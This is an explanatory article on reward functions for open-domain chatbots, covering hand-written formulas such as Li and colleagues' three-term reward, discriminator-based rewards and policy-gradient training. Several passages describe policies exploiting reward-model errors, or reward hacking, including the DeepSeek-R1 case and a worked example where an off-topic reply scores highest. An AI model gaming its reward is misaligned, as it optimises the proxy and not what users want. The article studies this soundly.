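# Reward functions for open-domain chatbots: written by hand or learned from dialogue data

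## Why a chatbot without a task is hard to reward

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject and has no set task to complete. It can learn by trial and error. It produces replies, a reward function scores each reply or each conversation, and training adjusts the chatbot to raise the score. The reward function may be a handwritten formula or a model fitted to data such as people's ratings. Either way, someone has to decide what makes a conversation good, which is hard when there is no task whose completion can be checked.

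Conversations with a purpose are easier to reward. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a telephone system that gave information about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge, England. A caller could narrow the search by food, area and price, then ask for a phone number, an address or a postcode. The system lost one point per turn and gained 20 if the call succeeded, so a six-turn call scored 14 if the caller got everything and −6 if the call failed.

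Even this reward requires judgement. In one sample call, the researchers had told the caller to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller asked for the number, said thank you and hung up. The call failed against the instructions because the address never came up, but the caller rated it a success. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016), which used the same point values, handled such disagreements by training only on calls where the caller's rating matched the check against the instructions. That works only when researchers assign the tasks and so know what each caller was after. The figure of 20 can also be adjusted. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017) re-tuned the weight of success against length for each subject area, and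 needed 3,000 simulated training dialogues per area to find a good balance.

Small talk has no event that marks success, such as supplying a requested phone number. A user tells the chatbot about a bad weekend, it answers, and the conversation wanders until it stops. Length is still easy to count, but it doesn't clearly show whether the conversation went well. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) notes that designers penalise a form-filling system for every extra question but reward a conversational system for longer exchanges, provided that the statements are not trivial. Neither rule is reliable for small talk, since a long chat may be absorbing or going in circles, and a short one may have given the user exactly what they came for.

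Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates why open-ended replies are hard to reward with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chat model. A model's answer to who is president of the United States is either right or wrong, but a reader can only prefer one poem to the other. Lambert concludes that designers have no universally good reward function for chatbots.

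### Why imitation was not enough

One way around the problem is to train a chatbot to copy people instead of giving it a reward. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a neural network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each sentence from the one before it. Nobody has to define a good conversation, because the subtitles supply the replies to imitate. Vinyals and Le nonetheless described their program as "optimizing the wrong objective function", arguing that people talk to exchange information and pursue goals that extend beyond the next line.

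Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) documented one result of that mismatch in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They trained a similar network on 20 million subtitle pairs and listed the replies it rated most probable. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know.", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per word, or a probability of about 45% per word. "Twenty-five." scored −1.64, or about 19%. When the question was about its name, "I don't know." again ranked first, well ahead of "My name is Robert."

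A generic reply can be more probable than any specific one. The phrase "I don't know" fits almost any question and makes up 0.45% of the subtitle sentences, which is a lot for one phrase. Specific answers divide the probability among themselves. When characters are asked their age, some say twenty-five and others say eight, so each answer gets a small share. A program that looks for the most probable reply will therefore often choose one that has little to do with what the user said. People don't talk that way, and the survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) cites the finding that human text is on average less probable, word for word, than text from language models.

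Li and colleagues tried to reduce generic replies without changing the training. Their program generated a list of candidate replies and re-ranked it, favouring replies that made the user's message easier to guess. For example, "Twenty-five" suggests that the user asked about age, while "I don't know" could answer many questions. The replies became more varied, but longer conversations still broke down.

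In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. In one sample from the re-ranking version, the copies reached "See you later" and kept repeating it. In another, they got stuck trading "I don't know what you are talking about" for "You don't know what you are saying". The team then used 1,000 opening messages to measure how many turns a conversation lasted before it hit a stock dull phrase or a near-repetition. Conversations averaged 2.68 turns with a chatbot trained only to imitate dialogue and 3.40 with the re-ranking version. These figures are rough, because they depend on a list of eight dull phrases and a human partner would probably have changed the subject. The diagnosis is more convincing than the count. "See you later" is a good reply the first time, but training that compares one line at a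 time with a subtitle file ignores where a reply leads. To account for this, the team used reinforcement learning with a reward they wrote by hand.

### How training uses a reward

Reinforcement learning treats the chatbot as a policy, a probability distribution over replies given the conversation so far. An episode is one complete run, and training adds up the reward when it ends. An episode was a phone call in the restaurant system and a simulated conversation of at most five turns in the 2016 chatbot experiment. Lambert explains that in the standard method for training chat models on human preferences, an episode is a single message and a single reply.

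Policy-gradient training nudges the policy towards replies that earned more than usual. For an episode of one reply, the direction of the nudge is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is a reply drawn from the policy, and π is the policy's probability of giving that reply. θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and *J* is the policy's average reward. *R* is the reward for this reply, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward. ∇ is the change in θ that raises a quantity fastest, and 𝔼 is an average over many draws. In longer episodes, each reply adds its own term.

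Suppose a user asks "How old are you?" and the policy replies "I don't know" with probability 0.8 and "I'm 16, why are you asking?" with probability 0.2. The reward *R* is 0 for the dull reply and 1 for the lively one, so the average reward, which serves as the baseline *b*, is 0.2. *R* − *b* is then 0.8 for the lively reply and −0.2 for the dull one, so training makes the lively reply more likely whichever one the policy draws. If θ is a single number, the log-odds of the lively reply, one average step of size 1 raises that reply's probability from 0.20 to about 0.23, and repeated steps move it towards 1. The baseline makes individual steps vary less without changing the average step.

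This arithmetic would be the same whatever the reason the lively reply earned its point. If the reward function had given a point to any reply containing a question mark, the policy would have learned by the same steps to ask questions, whether or not they suited the conversation.

A designer can also use a reward without policy gradients. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot draws N candidate replies, scores them with a reward model (a trained model that computes a learned reward), and sends the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires extra computation for every reply. With the two replies above, ten draws would include the lively one 89% of the time. Trainers can also apply this selection earlier to filter training data, a method Lambert discusses under the name rejection sampling. They draw perhaps 10 to 30 candidates for each of many messages, keep those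 with the highest scores, and train the policy to imitate them.

All of this relies on the reward being right, but a learned reward is only approximately right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained only to maximise it may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.) As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the policy can still improve its reward, but it is penalised for raising the probability of replies that were unlikely under the starting model. A garbled reply therefore needs a very high score from the reward model to outweigh the penalty. The larger the designer makes the penalty, the closer the policy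 stays to the starting model and the less room it has to pursue the reward, errors included. According to Lambert, most training on human preferences in 2026 still uses the penalty, while many projects that train models on problems with checkable answers have switched it off.

### Three questions to ask of any reward

Choosing between writing a reward by hand and learning it from data involves several decisions that are important to keep separate: who defines what is good, what computes the score, and how much of the conversation the score takes into account.

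The restaurant system's reward was partly written by hand and partly learned. The designers set the 20 points for success and the penalty for each turn, and callers judged whether a call had succeeded. Su and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the callers' earlier verdicts to predict success, and the system then asked the caller only when the prediction was uncertain. Even a learned reward depends on the designer's judgement, since somebody has to choose whose opinions to collect and what to ask them.

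How much of the conversation is scored matters as much as who sets the standard. A score based on only one message and its reply would rate "See you later" the same the first time and the fifth. Scoring the whole conversation would account for the repetition, but the training algorithm would then have to infer from a single final score which of a dozen replies lowered it.

Open-domain chatbots have been trained with five main families of reward. Hand-written rewards use formulas for properties such as coherence and repetition, and the designer chooses how to weight them. Discriminators are classifiers trained to tell human replies from machine replies, and the chatbot is rewarded when the classifier labels its replies as human. User-signal rewards come from models that predict what users will do, such as reply, leave or press thumbs-up. A fourth family learns from people's judgements, either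 ratings of single replies or choices between two, and a model trained on such choices is called a preference model. In the newest family, a language model scores replies or conversations against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

Researchers have been dissatisfied with hand-written reward functions since the early experiments. Li and colleagues conceded in their 2016 paper that a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and wrote that the system would ideally receive its rewards from people.

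### What has changed since the first experiments

The chatbots in those experiments were very weak by present standards. Vinyals and Le's chatbot correctly answered that two plus two is four, but gave ten minus two as "seventy - two". It said it was a lawyer when asked about its job, then a doctor when the question was reworded. Developers now test chat models on competition mathematics and on repairs to real software. Li and colleagues ran their 2015 network on a single graphics processor, whereas Lambert reports that one trial run in 2026 research on reinforcement learning for language models can take 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. Measurements from 2016 to 2024 are therefore historical, and a reward that failed on a small network in 2016 might do better with a stronger model.

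The early researchers' reasoning about rewards has held up better. Much of the recent progress came from tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In that respect, these tasks are more like the restaurant call than small talk. For open conversation, trainers still try to raise a score that stands in for what users want. Lambert associates pushing such a score too far with long-winded answers and flattery, whereas the fault of the 2015 networks was answering "I don't know".

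## Rewards written as formulas

When a designer writes a reward by hand, the chatbot still generates its own replies. Older programs needed handwritten rules to produce them. ELIZA, from 1966, searched the user's message for a keyword and applied a rule that turned the message into an answer. The number of rules in such systems rises sharply as they become more sophisticated, according to Jiwei Li's dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020). A reward formula can stay short because it only scores replies that a trained network has written.

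The best argument for a formula is that it lets a designer specify behaviour that the dialogue data lack. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) describes two attempts to stop a chatbot repeating itself. The first labelled training replies by how repetitive they were and trained the network to follow the label. It failed because the human conversations contained too few repetitive replies for the network to learn what the label meant. The second used a rule that lowered the score of word pairs the chatbot had already used. This rule needed no examples, and it worked.

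A formula also requires no collected ratings and is easy to inspect. If the chatbot picks up an odd habit, the designer can look for the term that rewards it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rules for similar reasons when it trained a reasoning model on mathematics, coding and logic. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them took a lot of computation. The model tended to mix English and Chinese in its written reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

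The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) attributes the recent prominence of rule-based rewards to that model's success. But the example applies only partly to conversation, because for general requests DeepSeek used learned reward models to capture human preferences in what it called "complex and nuanced scenarios".

### Three terms and their weights

The 2016 experiment in which two copies of a chatbot talked to each other remains the clearest attempt to write down what makes small talk good. Li and colleagues gave every reply a score made of three terms:

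$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

The term *r*₁ is ease of answering. The team listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and measured how likely each one was as an answer to the chatbot's new reply *a*:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a)$$

*S* is the list of dull replies, *N*ₛ is the number of words in the reply *s*, and *p* is the probability according to a network trained only to imitate subtitles. *r*₁ is 1.5 if the dull replies have a probability of about 22% per word, and 3.0 if they have a probability of 5% per word. The list has only eight phrases, but Li and colleagues expected the term to work for other dull replies too, since the network represents many of them in similar ways and a remark that makes one less likely should make similar ones less likely.

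Information flow, *r*₂, is a penalty for saying the same thing twice. The network's encoder turns each turn into a list of numbers, *h*, and the formula compares the chatbot's new turn with its own previous one:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{\text{previous}}, h_{\text{new}})$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. A repeated turn therefore gets no reward, and the reward rises as the cosine falls towards 0.

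Li and colleagues added coherence, *r*₃, because a reply could score well on the other terms while being ungrammatical or irrelevant:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid q, p_{\text{own}}) + \frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)$$

Here *q* is the partner's last message and *p*ₒwₙ is the chatbot's own turn before that. One term of the formula measures how probable the reply is after those two turns. The other uses a network trained in reverse to measure how predictable the partner's message is from the reply. The team had used the same idea in 2015 to re-rank candidate replies. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the highest possible value of *r*₃ is zero.

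The formula is easier to inspect than its components. Anyone can read the list of eight phrases, but all three terms depend on networks fitted to subtitles, and nobody can tell from two lists of numbers why their cosine is 0.3. The weights by themselves also don't show how much each term affects the decision. A term that varies widely from reply to reply can outweigh one with a larger weight that hardly varies, so coherence's weight of 0.5 doesn't make it half of the decision.

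### Practice conversations between two copies

The network first learned to imitate about 80 million subtitle pairs, taking the previous two sentences as input. Policy-gradient training then optimized only the coherence score, because a policy that mostly produced "I don't know" would have had little variety to learn from. Finally, the two copies talked to each other and trained on the full reward.

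Each practice conversation began with a line from the subtitles. Some lines make poor openings (the team's example is "why?"), so Li and colleagues started from 10 million messages and kept the 800,000 least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". The two copies of the program then took turns replying. The program considered five candidate replies at each turn, so the number of possible conversations grew fivefold with every turn, reaching 3,125 after five. The team therefore limited conversations to two turns at the start of training and at most five later.

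To make the policy look ahead, the team credited every reply with the rewards of the whole conversation:

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_i \nabla \log p(a_i \mid p_i, q_i)\,\sum_j R_j$$

*R*ⱼ is the score of the *j*th reply. When a conversation gets stuck on "See you later", the low scores of the later turns count against the first farewell, even if it scored well by itself. The method is crude because it also penalizes good replies in bad conversations. Over many conversations, though, replies that tend to lead to good exchanges should receive higher rewards on average.

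### How an off-topic reply can win

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact, and the 2016 paper contains no such calculation. Suppose the chatbot has said that it stayed in on Saturday, and the user answers, "I had an awful weekend." The chatbot has three candidate replies.

| Candidate reply | Cosine with own last turn | Ease *r*₁ | Information flow *r*₂ | Coherence *r*₃ | Weighted total |
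|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know what you mean." | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.223 | −3.0 | −1.069 |
| "What went wrong?" | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.693 | −3.5 | −0.827 |
| "Do you own a bicycle?" | 0.01 | 3.0 | 4.605 | −5.0 | −0.599 |

The formula scores the dull reply below "What went wrong?", as its designers intended. "What went wrong?" is a little less probable as a line of dialogue, but it is much harder to answer with a stock phrase. However, the bicycle reply scores higher than both.

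The coherence term does penalize the bicycle question for having nothing to do with the weekend. The question scores 1.5 points lower on coherence than "What went wrong?", which lowers its reward by 0.75 after weighting. But it scores 3.912 points higher on information flow because it resembles nothing the chatbot said before, and this adds 0.978. With these numbers, the bicycle question gets the higher total reward whenever its cosine is below about 0.025.

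The logarithm causes the problem. Ease of answering and coherence change by modest amounts between plausible replies, whereas the negative logarithm of the cosine grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero. Every tenfold drop in the cosine adds 0.576 to the total reward, however irrelevant the reply already is. The formula is undefined when the cosine is negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The paper doesn't report what cosines occurred in training or how the program handled negative ones, so we can't tell how often this mattered in practice.

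A designer who noticed the problem could fix it quickly by replacing the logarithm with one minus the cosine, which keeps the term between 0 and 2. The totals become −1.075 for the dull reply, −0.875 for "What went wrong?" and −1.503 for the bicycle reply, which is now last. An advantage of hand-written rewards is that both the mistake and the remedy can be seen in the formula. However, such a mistake is easy to miss, because the original formula looks sensible until someone puts numbers in it.

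### What the 2016 formula achieved

Simulated conversations lasted an average of 4.48 turns under the full reward before a dull phrase or near-repetition ended the count, compared with 3.40 for the re-ranking version. The reward also penalised dull answers and repetition, so the higher count mainly shows that training improved something close to what it was optimising.

Human judges provide a better test. Li and colleagues had three judges compare each of 200 pairs of simulated five-turn conversations. The judges preferred the version trained on the full reward 72% of the time and the re-ranking version 12%, and the rest were ties. On 500 single replies, they preferred the fully trained version by only 40% to 36%. When asked which of two single replies would be easier to respond to, judges chose the fully trained version 52% of the time and the re-ranking version 23%, so the ease-of-answering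 formula apparently captured a quality that people recognise.

The gap between the two quality results makes sense, because the team trained the policy on where replies lead, which a judge can't see from a single reply. Some of the new replies were livelier. Asked "Do you play football?", the re-ranking version said no, while the fully trained one said, "Yes. I love football!" The fully trained version also tended to end with a question. But the judges were reading conversations between two copies of the same program, which is the setup it was trained in. Nobody in the experiment chatted with the program and then reported whether they had enjoyed it.

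The failures follow from what the formula leaves out. In one simulated conversation, the two copies kept repeating three lines: "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." Because two speakers were alternating through three lines, neither said the same line twice in a row. The information-flow term compares only a speaker's consecutive turns, so it did not penalize the repetition. Li and colleagues blamed the loop on how little of the conversation the program took into account.

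They also found that the chatbot sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, which they attributed to a trade-off in the reward between relevance and avoiding repetition. The bicycle example shows one way this could happen, though the error analysis doesn't establish it as the cause. A longer memory and a bounded term would deal with these two faults, but not with the team's larger objection that no manual formula covers everything in an ideal conversation.

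### Which properties people noticed

Li and colleagues chose their terms by thinking about conversation, while See and colleagues tested such choices on people. They varied four properties of a chatbot (repetition, use of rare words, relatedness to the user's last message, and how often it asked questions) and had crowdworkers chat with 28 versions for six turns each. More than 100 workers rated each version on eight qualities, including how much they enjoyed the conversation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The workers played assigned characters and were told to get to know their partner.

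No reinforcement learning took place. In one of the two methods, the program scored every possible next word *w* by its log-probability plus a weighted sum of features:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w) + \sum_i w_i f_i(w)$$

A feature *f*ᵢ might be 1 if the word would complete a word pair the chatbot had already used, and the designer picks its weight *w*ᵢ. This is in effect a hand-written reward, applied while the program composes a reply instead of during training. The other method, the labelling approach, had failed for repetition but worked well for questions. The experiment therefore shows which properties people want more or less of, but not how a policy would behave after long training on them. Saleh and colleagues later examined that question with five hand-written rewards.

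In the uncontrolled chatbot, 47% of word pairs had already appeared in its own earlier turns, compared with 4.65% in the human conversations. Controlling this repetition produced the largest gain, raising average enjoyment from 2.35 to 2.89, while human partners scored 3.31. The version with the best question rate reached 3.07, and the best version with rarer words reached 2.99 or 3.00, depending on the method. These further gains are much less certain, because individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9. With roughly 100 workers per version, even the largest further gain, a raw difference of 0.18, could easily be chance.

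The preferred settings differed from human behavior. At the best-rated repetition settings, the chatbot repeated fewer word pairs than people do. The most enjoyable chatbot asked a question in 65.7% of its turns, while people did so in 28.8% of theirs. This is good evidence that a designer may want behavior that a chatbot wouldn't learn by copying human conversations, at least when strangers are told to get acquainted. Even when the chatbot asked a question on practically every turn, only 11.9% of workers said it asked too many. See and colleagues doubted that people would be so patient in ordinary social life.

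Rewarding the chatbot for staying related to the user's last message did not make it more enjoyable. The measure of relatedness was the cosine similarity between a candidate word and that message. Enjoyment was 3.01 without the measure, 2.88 with a weight of 5, 2.39 with a weight of 10 and 2.10 with a weight of 13. See and colleagues had checked 100 examples beforehand and concluded that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener. The researchers suggested that the workers were less tolerant of slightly nonsensical replies than they were, and more tolerant of bland ones. Staying on topic may still matter a great deal to people, since the result concerns only one rough measure of it. But it does show that designers can misjudge what users will notice, even after looking at examples.

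The formulas also had unintended effects. Rewarding question words produced "What???????" and "Who? When? How?", while penalising them would discourage an ordinary sentence such as "I'm learning how to knit". The penalty for repeated word pairs suppressed questions, because many questions contain "do you" or "what is". A heavy weight on relatedness turned an answer about going for coffee into a list of drinks. These results came from a small 2019 network, and a current model would probably make the same mistakes in more fluent sentences.

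### Paying for useful questions

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) reward a question for what the chatbot learns from it, because counting question marks doesn't measure whether a question was worth asking. They study information-seeking rather than small talk, and they removed greetings from their data. A user types something like "Palo Alto Japanese food" and leaves out the budget, the occasion and the wish for a private room. Seven current models, some of them among the strongest available, asked a question first on fewer than 11% of such vague requests.

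The researchers took complete requests from a commercial assistant, broke each into separate pieces of information, and deleted some of the pieces. A simulated user, played by a language model, reveals a missing piece only if the chatbot asks about it. The immediate reward for a question is

$$R_{\text{imm}} = \alpha\,\min(|\Delta|,\ \delta_{\max})$$

where |Δ| is the number of new pieces the question brings out, α sets the size of the reward, and δₘₐₓ is a cap. To this they add a look-ahead value, the average quality of the final answers that the conversation could still lead to, minus a charge for every turn taken. A question that brings out nothing receives the average look-ahead value of the alternatives minus the charge for one turn, so asking for the sake of asking doesn't pay.

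The cap is there because training compares candidate questions with each other, subtracting the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. In an invented example that leaves out the look-ahead value, three questions bring out one, two and five pieces. Without a cap, their relative scores are −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so training would discourage the question that brought out two pieces. With a cap of two, the scores become −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so training would encourage that question even though another in the group brought out more. Li and colleagues' information-flow term had no such limit.

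Training raised the share of requests on which a 27-billion-parameter model asked a question from 1.6% to 88.4% when the purpose was unclear, and from 2.0% to 91.2% when details were missing as well. On complete requests, where a question only wastes time, the trained model asked 5.2% of the time. Simply instructing the model to ask when necessary worked much less well, as it then asked on fewer than half of the vague requests and on 42.8% of the complete ones. Removing the look-ahead value from the reward made the final answers cover less of what users wanted, and removing the immediate reward made the model learn less per question.

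Zhang and colleagues describe their gains as a likely upper bound, because the simulated user always cooperates when asked the right question. The reward has a more basic limitation for small talk, because it depends on researchers knowing which details they deleted and counting how many come back. When someone mentions a bad weekend, there is no list of missing details to check against, and the person might not want questions at all.

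### Rules that a reply must pass

Designers in 2026 still use formulas for conversation without a task, mostly to catch obvious faults. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trains models to play characters in games. Its fine-tuned models sometimes rambled, broke the format that separates speech from actions, or copied their own earlier lines word for word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* that such faults suit reinforcement learning because a program can check for them and because they occur only some of the time, so there are good replies to compare with the bad ones during training.

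Their reward is the lowest of three scores, each of which is either 0 or 1:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\ r_{\text{length}},\ r_{\text{diversity}})$$

A reply passes the length check if its spoken text, excluding descriptions of actions, is 1 to 100 characters long. To check diversity, the program compares each sentence with every earlier sentence spoken by the same character. It divides the number of different letter pairs the two sentences share by the number of different pairs found in either, and the reply fails if any result exceeds 0.4.

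Taking the minimum prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on another, as happened with the bicycle, so a reply that is too long scores badly however novel it is. Because the comparison covers the whole conversation, the program would also detect a repeated "How old are you?" Two other projects from 2026 check less of the conversation. *PersuaRL* (2026), on persuasive conversations about insurance, penalises words shared with the chatbot's previous reply, and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) scores shared word pairs in the same way, on a scale from 0 to 1. A three-line loop could escape both penalties, as it did in 2016. Both projects also use scores from a language model for qualities that are harder to put in a formula.

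Kuaishou's rule catches copying, but a character can be tedious without copying. "See you later" and "See you soon" share 5 of 14 letter pairs, or 0.36, so a character could say one after the other and pass. The designers are also relying on the model to make sense already, because the reward doesn't check relevance. The bicycle question would get the maximum reward.

Training the eight-billion-parameter version on these rules raised its diversity score from 85.2 to 94.9 out of 100 and its length score from 81.8 to 98.5. Both tests closely resemble the reward, using the same measure of overlap and a similar length limit, so they have the same weakness as the 2016 turn count. Scores that the rules didn't directly target changed less. Language quality, as judged by another model, rose from 94.7 to 96.5, and faithfulness to the character stayed at about 86. Even a real improvement wouldn't prove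 that the rules were responsible. *Sailing by the Stars* cites a finding that random or incorrect rewards worked like correct ones for some models, including one trained for mathematics. A comparison run with a meaningless reward would show whether the rules were responsible here.

Wang and colleagues concede that neither their reward nor their tests cover whether a character is interesting, which they think often matters more to players than accuracy. See and colleagues' experiments with rare words show why it is hard to write a formula for being interesting. Judges who compared conversations side by side found a chatbot with a strong preference for rare words more interesting than the plain version 84.1% of the time, but workers who chatted with it rated it less fluent and said it made less sense. When the weight on rare words was raised further, the chatbot told a law student, "I majored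 in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

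## Rewards for sounding human

Designers who can't say what makes a conversation interesting can still use conversations between people to train a discriminator, a classifier that rewards a chatbot for passing as human. Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its answers from a person's, inspired this approach.

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) argued for this reward in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, a year after publishing their three-term formula. They had already conceded that no manual formula covers everything, and they now said that a good chatbot's replies should be indistinguishable from human ones. Human dialogue is plentiful, and nobody has to rate it. A discriminator can also detect faults that no designer thought of, and retraining it after the chatbot has corrected one fault may reveal another.

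Imitation training measures the probability the policy assigns to a human reply, whereas a discriminator scores the policy's own replies. If the policy answers "I don't know" far too often, the discriminator can learn to treat that phrase as a sign of a machine.

### Training against a discriminator

The method uses two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator is the chatbot's policy, which reads the last two utterances and writes a reply. Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate film subtitles. The discriminator reads the same two utterances and a reply, and gives the probability that a person wrote the reply. They also trained the discriminator in advance, on human replies and replies from the generator.

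Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Draw a message and its human reply from the subtitles, and have the generator answer the same message.
2. Update the discriminator, labelling one reply human and the other machine. Do steps 1 and 2 five times.
3. Draw another message, have the generator answer it, and score the answer with the discriminator.
4. Update the generator once, using that score as the reward.
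5. Update the generator on the human reply to the same message as well.

Step 4 is ordinary policy-gradient training. The reward *R* is the discriminator's probability of "human", and a third network estimates the baseline *b*.

A single score for a whole reply doesn't distinguish its good words from its bad ones. Suppose the message is "what's your name", a person answered "I am John", and the generator answers "I don't know". The low score counts equally against all three words, although "I" was a good start. Li and colleagues therefore scored unfinished replies too. After each word, the generator completed the reply five times, and the average score of the five completions became the reward for that word. In an invented example, completions of "I" might average 0.4, because some of them give a name, while completions of "I don't" average 0.1, so "don't" gets a much lower reward than "I".

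This takes a lot of computation, since a 20-word reply needs 100 completions. One batch of 128 examples took about a minute on a single graphics processor, so the team spread the work over eight. They also tried training the discriminator to score unfinished replies directly, which was faster but made the discriminator less accurate.

Li and colleagues included step 5 because without it, the generator's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human text, rose sharply within a few hours of training. They attribute this to a few unlucky updates that make the generator worse. The discriminator then identifies nearly all the generator's replies as machine-written and gives them low scores. The generator can't learn from low scores alone what a good reply would look like, and it is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

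To fix this, Li and colleagues also trained the generator on human replies, giving each a reward of 1. This is the same as ordinary imitation training, as they noted, so their chatbot never learned from the discriminator alone.

### What an ideal discriminator measures

A short calculation shows what this reward encourages and why the signal can disappear. Take one message, and suppose that people give the reply *y* with probability *p*_human(*y*) and the policy gives it with probability *p*_machine(*y*). The discriminator sees equal numbers of human and machine replies and assigns *y* a probability *D* of being human. Standard training maximises the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Leaving out a constant factor of one half, the reply *y* contributes

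$$p_{\text{human}}\log D + p_{\text{machine}}\log(1-D)$$

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), which sets this problem as an exercise, has the reader imagine that the discriminator can choose *D* independently for every input. Each contribution then has its own maximum, where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{D}-\frac{p_{\text{machine}}}{1-D}=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
D^*=\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{human}}+p_{\text{machine}}}$$

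The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum.

The ideal score therefore depends on how often people give a reply compared with how often the policy gives it. Suppose people answer a question about their age with "I don't know" 5% of the time and the policy does so 40% of the time. The reply scores 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or 0.11. If people say "Twenty-five" 2% of the time and the policy says it 0.5% of the time, that reply scores 0.80. The dull reply scores badly because the policy overuses it, and its score would rise to 0.5 if the policy used it as often as people do.

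When the policy matches people on every reply, there is no difference left to detect, so *D* is one half everywhere. The average reward is also one half, so *R* − *b* is zero for every reply and the average update is zero. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), from which Li and colleagues borrowed the idea, proves that the generator's objective reaches its minimum only at this point.

The signal also vanishes when the policy fails badly. If the discriminator scores every machine reply near 0, the baseline is also near 0, and again no reply scores much above or below it. Li and colleagues described this breakdown. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that the human and machine distributions tend to be far apart when training starts, which is one reason to begin with a generator that already imitates people fairly well.

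The calculation also shows why the discriminator needs regular retraining. Against a fixed discriminator, the policy in the example would get the highest reward by answering "Twenty-five" every time. After retraining, that reply would score 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02. A real discriminator, like any learned reward, also has errors that the policy can exploit.

### How well adversarial training worked

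Li and colleagues had three judges compare their new chatbot with the re-ranking version from 2015 on 200 items. On single replies, the judges preferred the new chatbot 62% of the time and the re-ranking version 18% of the time, and the rest were ties. On three-turn conversations between two copies of the same chatbot, they preferred the new one by 72% to 10%.

The 2016 formula had barely beaten re-ranking on single replies, and Li and colleagues took the difference as evidence that the adversarial reward was more general. The comparison is indirect, since no judge saw the two chatbots side by side. The 2017 chatbot also used some hand-made rules. The team removed training replies of fewer than five words, gave dull sentences less weight in training, and penalised words the chatbot had already used. They applied the same rules to their standard networks, so the rules probably don't explain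 the wins over re-ranking, but they could explain part of the improvement since 2016.

The team also trained a separate evaluator to distinguish human dialogue from machine dialogue. A perfect chatbot would fool it half the time. As a check, they measured how easily a classifier could distinguish each chatbot's replies from randomly chosen human replies, which usually make no sense in context.

| How the chatbot produced its replies | Fooled the evaluator | Accuracy in telling them from random human replies |
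|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most probable word each time | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Re-ranking for relevance | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training, one reward per word | 9.8% | 95.2% |
| Imitation, words drawn at random from the policy's probabilities | 37.2% | 67.9% |

The evaluator still recognised the best adversarial chatbot as a machine about nine times out of ten, but people clearly preferred its replies. When a chatbot is this much weaker than a person, making its dialogue slightly more human can be a noticeable improvement.

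The last row is more worrying for the approach, because drawing words at random fooled the evaluator almost four times as often as adversarial training did, even though the replies were sometimes incoherent. One read "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Perhaps the evaluator had learned to associate safe, predictable wording with machines, so erratic wording passed as human. The discriminator used in training had a similar structure, so it may have had the same weakness. Li and colleagues also tested evaluators on cases with known answers, such as human replies set against random ones. The fooling rate for the evaluator behind these results was off by an average of about 19 percentage points.

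The adversarial method did not clearly help when the team tried it on machine translation. They suspected that it works best where many different outputs are acceptable, which would make it well suited to small talk.

Ludwig (2017), in *End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents*, trained a chatbot without policy gradients. Li and colleagues' discriminator receives finished words, and a small change in the generator's probabilities may not change which word comes out. Ludwig's discriminator receives the generator's whole list of probabilities for the next word, so its error can pass back through them and adjust the generator directly. Ludwig reported significant gains over imitation training, although this method too alternated adversarial training with imitation.

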